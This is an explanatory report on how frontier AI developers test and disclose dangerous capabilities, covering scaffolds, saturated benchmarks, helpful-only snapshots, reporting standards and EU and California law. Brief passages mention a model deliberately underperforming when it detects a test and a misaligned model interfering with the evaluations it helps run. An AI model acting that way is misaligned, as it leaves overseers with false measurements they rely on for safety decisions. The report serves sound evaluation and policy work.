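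*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the common approach of testing for precursor abilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one and so give a developer time to prepare. The approach fails if the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test or at the same time as the precursor. Opus 4.6's partial successes at building exploits were such a precursor, and Mythos Preview followed within months.

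Even if a model suddenly gains an ability that could be misused, sufficiently thorough tests could still detect it. To manage misuse, a developer therefore needs good measurements more than good forecasts, but it has to measure often. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved noticeably between two checkpoints of the same model, so a test of the first checkpoint would have been out of date by the second.

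## What the tests can miss and what developers disclose

Two testers can get different scores from the same model on the same test, because scores depend on the tools and computing time they allow it and on which version of the model they use. Readers can account for these differences only if the testers describe what they did, and companies vary widely in how much they disclose.

### Weak elicitation

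A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, use tools and keep track of a long task. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an experimental scaffold more than doubled its score on one AI research task. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with a standard scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the standard scaffold, so OpenAI's model could look clearly worse or about as good, depending on which scaffold it used.

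More computing time usually helps as well. Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score rose from 55.1% at the lowest effort setting to 65.4% at the highest. But on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, the model scored 62.7% at the second-highest setting and 59.5% at the highest. Testers therefore need to try several settings.

These are ordinary tasks, but hazardous tasks with many steps probably depend on the setup just as much. OpenAI calls its GPT-6 Astra results a lower bound, because further training, longer attempts or another scaffold might bring out more ability. If a model scores 55% and the company's threshold is 60%, a scaffold that adds ten points would put it over. Bowen and colleagues sensibly recommend a safety margin for such gains, but nobody knows how large it should be.

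Scores can also be too high. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw, and the model failed to build a working exploit for it. The model then recalled a different flaw and used it to take full control. The result doesn't show that the model could have exploited a flaw it had never read about.

A model may also underperform when it detects a test, and then even careful elicitation would give too low a score.

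Developers increasingly use models to run their tests. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 debug the software used to test it and analyse results under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could interfere with such work, though it found no sign that this one had harmful goals. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that most of what Anthropic reported was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. An ordinary bug that both the model and the staff missed seems more likely than sabotage, and it could raise or lower a score.

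### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when strong models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer rank them. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, but Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 (1 − 0.9³⁰), so it could score nearly the same as a model that never fails. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, but Cybench could hardly have measured the difference.

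Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its hacking tests. That is slightly overstated, since the model scored 66% on one of them, CyberGym, with one attempt per task. A better reason to replace the tests is that Anthropic's staff had also seen the model do things the tests didn't measure.

OpenAI has retired the two hacking tests it used for its High level, and it is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests. It also introduced a test for more advanced biological ability, in which models designed DNA to bind to particular proteins. Other software predicted how well each design would work, and no laboratory checked the designs. OpenAI is dropping this test too, because a model could raise its score by learning the software's mistakes. Replacing a test also interrupts the tracking of trends, since scores on the new test can't be compared directly with scores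 on the old one.

As tests saturate, companies rely more on judgment. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but described the decision as less clear than it would like, partly because it had little access to restricted information about who might attempt such an attack and what they would need. It made the same decision about Claude Mythos 5 with even less confidence. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which the threshold decision alone does not show.

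### Which version takes the test

A helpful-only version is supposed to be the same model without refusals, but the training that produces it can have side effects. It may still refuse some requests, or it may become too ready to agree with a user who is wrong, which could lower its score on a task where the right answer is that the user's plan won't work. These side effects vary from model to model, and better training can reduce them.

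On simple questions of fact, the difference seems small. Bowen and colleagues found that helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models refused far less but did about as well on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. On harder tasks, the helpful-only version can do better or worse, as GPT-6 Astra's did on OpenAI's biology prediction tasks. On the task about how a virus and its host evolve together, its error was 12.58, compared with 13.13 for the main model. OpenAI uses the better of the two results.

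For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with safety training, and the final model. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on hacking or on working independently. Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot, and many of its published results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

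Reporting the highest score from any snapshot on each test is a good way to avoid underestimating a model, but it tends to inflate the reported score. Suppose five snapshots each have a true score of 60%, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the five will score about 63.5% on average. A company that tests more snapshots will therefore tend to report higher scores, even if its model is no better. The biology and hacking scores may also come from different snapshots, so no single snapshot may have achieved all the reported results.

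Anthropic also checked its dangerous-capability tests for remaining refusals and deliberate underperformance. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, it had another model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, including some from a helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic calls the check lightweight.

### Reporting both sides of the safeguards

Bowen and colleagues, who want companies to report results both with and without refusals, reviewed what the leading companies had published by March 2025.

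| Company and models | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, as thresholds crossed or not | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |

Even the entries marked "yes" left questions unanswered. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions but did not state how often they still refused. Meta published only one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reporting no meaningful benefit to malicious actors. In Meta's hacking tests, the models it described as having no guardrails kept refusing.

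Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment on four models that showed why both kinds of result matter. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models rarely refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

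| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Testing only knowledge makes GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, and o1, Claude and Gemini look equally safe when only compliance is tested. If the limit on chemistry knowledge is 60%, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, o1 might be fit for a monitored service, and Claude and Gemini might be safe to download. If the limit is 80%, all four might be fit for release. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that their limits are arbitrary.

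With 39 requests, 10–15% is only four to six answers, which is too few to rank the three models that answered less often. The gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which may have made it more likely to answer them.

One objection is that further testing is unnecessary once a company has shown that a model can't do serious harm or that its safeguards hold, because one good argument for safety is enough. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results also help people prepare for later models. The reply is convincing for governments and outside researchers, who have to plan for more than one release.

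Another objection is that making a helpful-only version creates another model that could be stolen. This is a real risk for a company that would otherwise never make one. The objection applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which already make them for their own tests.

### Practice since then

OpenAI and Anthropic now report both kinds of result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports some scores from a helpful-only version and how well the released version resists attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card includes helpful-only testing and refusal rates for harmful requests.

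However, refusal rates and capability scores usually come from different sets of questions, so a reader can't combine them to find the share of harmful requests that get useful help. SecureBio came closer to measuring this share with GPT-6.2 Astra by giving the same tasks to versions with different safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025. For chemical and biological risks, it named tests from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Google's disclosures had clearly improved since Gemini 1.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google gave scores, human comparisons and its own risk levels, and disclosed that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for hacking. Google has since published separate safety reports, including one on Gemini 3 Pro.

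Meta had changed much less. For Llama 4, it said that experts had designed tests of whether the model could help attackers, but it gave no methods or scope for the tests on chemical and biological weapons. The comparison listed no chemical, biological or hacking tests from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These entries are a year old, and they show which tests a company described, not how good the tests were. But Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which were among the companies that disclosed the least, had all released the weights of these models, and safeguards matter least once people have downloaded a model.

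### Standards for reporting and outside testing

A company can publish a score without giving enough detail to interpret it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to state:

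- what threat a test relates to, and what result would cause concern or rule it out
- how many questions there are, and how people or software grade the answers
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards and what elicitation
- the average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts did, or why a human comparison isn't feasible
- what the company concluded, what evidence would change its mind, and whether anyone notable disagreed

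Answers to these questions would reveal many of the problems in the evidence on harmful capability. Knowing the number of runs and the uncertainty makes readers less likely to mistake noise for progress. A description of the experts helps explain why a model can seem better than people on one test and worse on a similar one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card already gives the number of questions, the scoring method and an expert baseline for each High-level biology test. But the standard covers only reporting, so a company could comply with it while describing a poor test.

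STREAM also calls for companies to report how long they had to interpret the results before release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It reported the model's missing refusals within four days of getting access, so even a short outside test can be useful. But a short test leaves little time for slow work such as trials with people.

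The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Access has improved since Bowen and colleagues found that outside groups mostly tested released versions. SecureBio has tested OpenAI models without refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities with safeguards off.

### What the law requires

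The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must include relevant test results, describe how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. Bowen and colleagues had welcomed a similar comparison in an earlier draft of the code. Signatories must also normally bring in independent evaluators, but there are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

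Most of this detail goes to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and the code lets developers remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. Its main testing duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

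SB 53 doesn't specifically require tests of a version of the model without refusals. A company could comply by summarizing its tests of the released model, if those were the tests its own published safety framework called for. The EU code comes closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, but under it the results go mainly to regulators.

### What should stay private

The case for withholding detail is strongest for test questions and answers about weapons. Correct answers to hazardous questions are themselves hazardous, and a precise account of how testers got a model's best performance could help someone misuse the model. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them. OpenAI has kept its 60 questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge private, so models are less likely to have trained on them, but the scores are harder for outsiders to check.

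McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need enough detail to find mistakes, repeat tests where possible and prepare for dangerous abilities before they arrive. They also point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. An AI company that chooses its own tests, grades them and publishes only its conclusion is asking for a lot of trust. OpenAI asked for similar trust when it published only selected weapons examples for GPT-4.

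The two sides partly agree. Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may keep sensitive methods and exact scores from the public if they disclose whether a model crossed a threshold and give the withheld details to a government body. McCaslin and colleagues would also let companies leave out hazardous details, as long as an independent third party sees them and the company publishes that party's statement. Companies already publish thresholds, many scores and the general design of their tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* gave openness with the public and security researchers as the reason.

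Sample questions and elicitation methods are harder to agree on. STREAM calls for an example question with a response, and for enough detail about elicitation to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. A harmless example can show the format of a test but not how difficult its most dangerous questions are. A third party's statement is probably the best substitute for publishing those questions, if the third party has seen them and had time to run the test itself.
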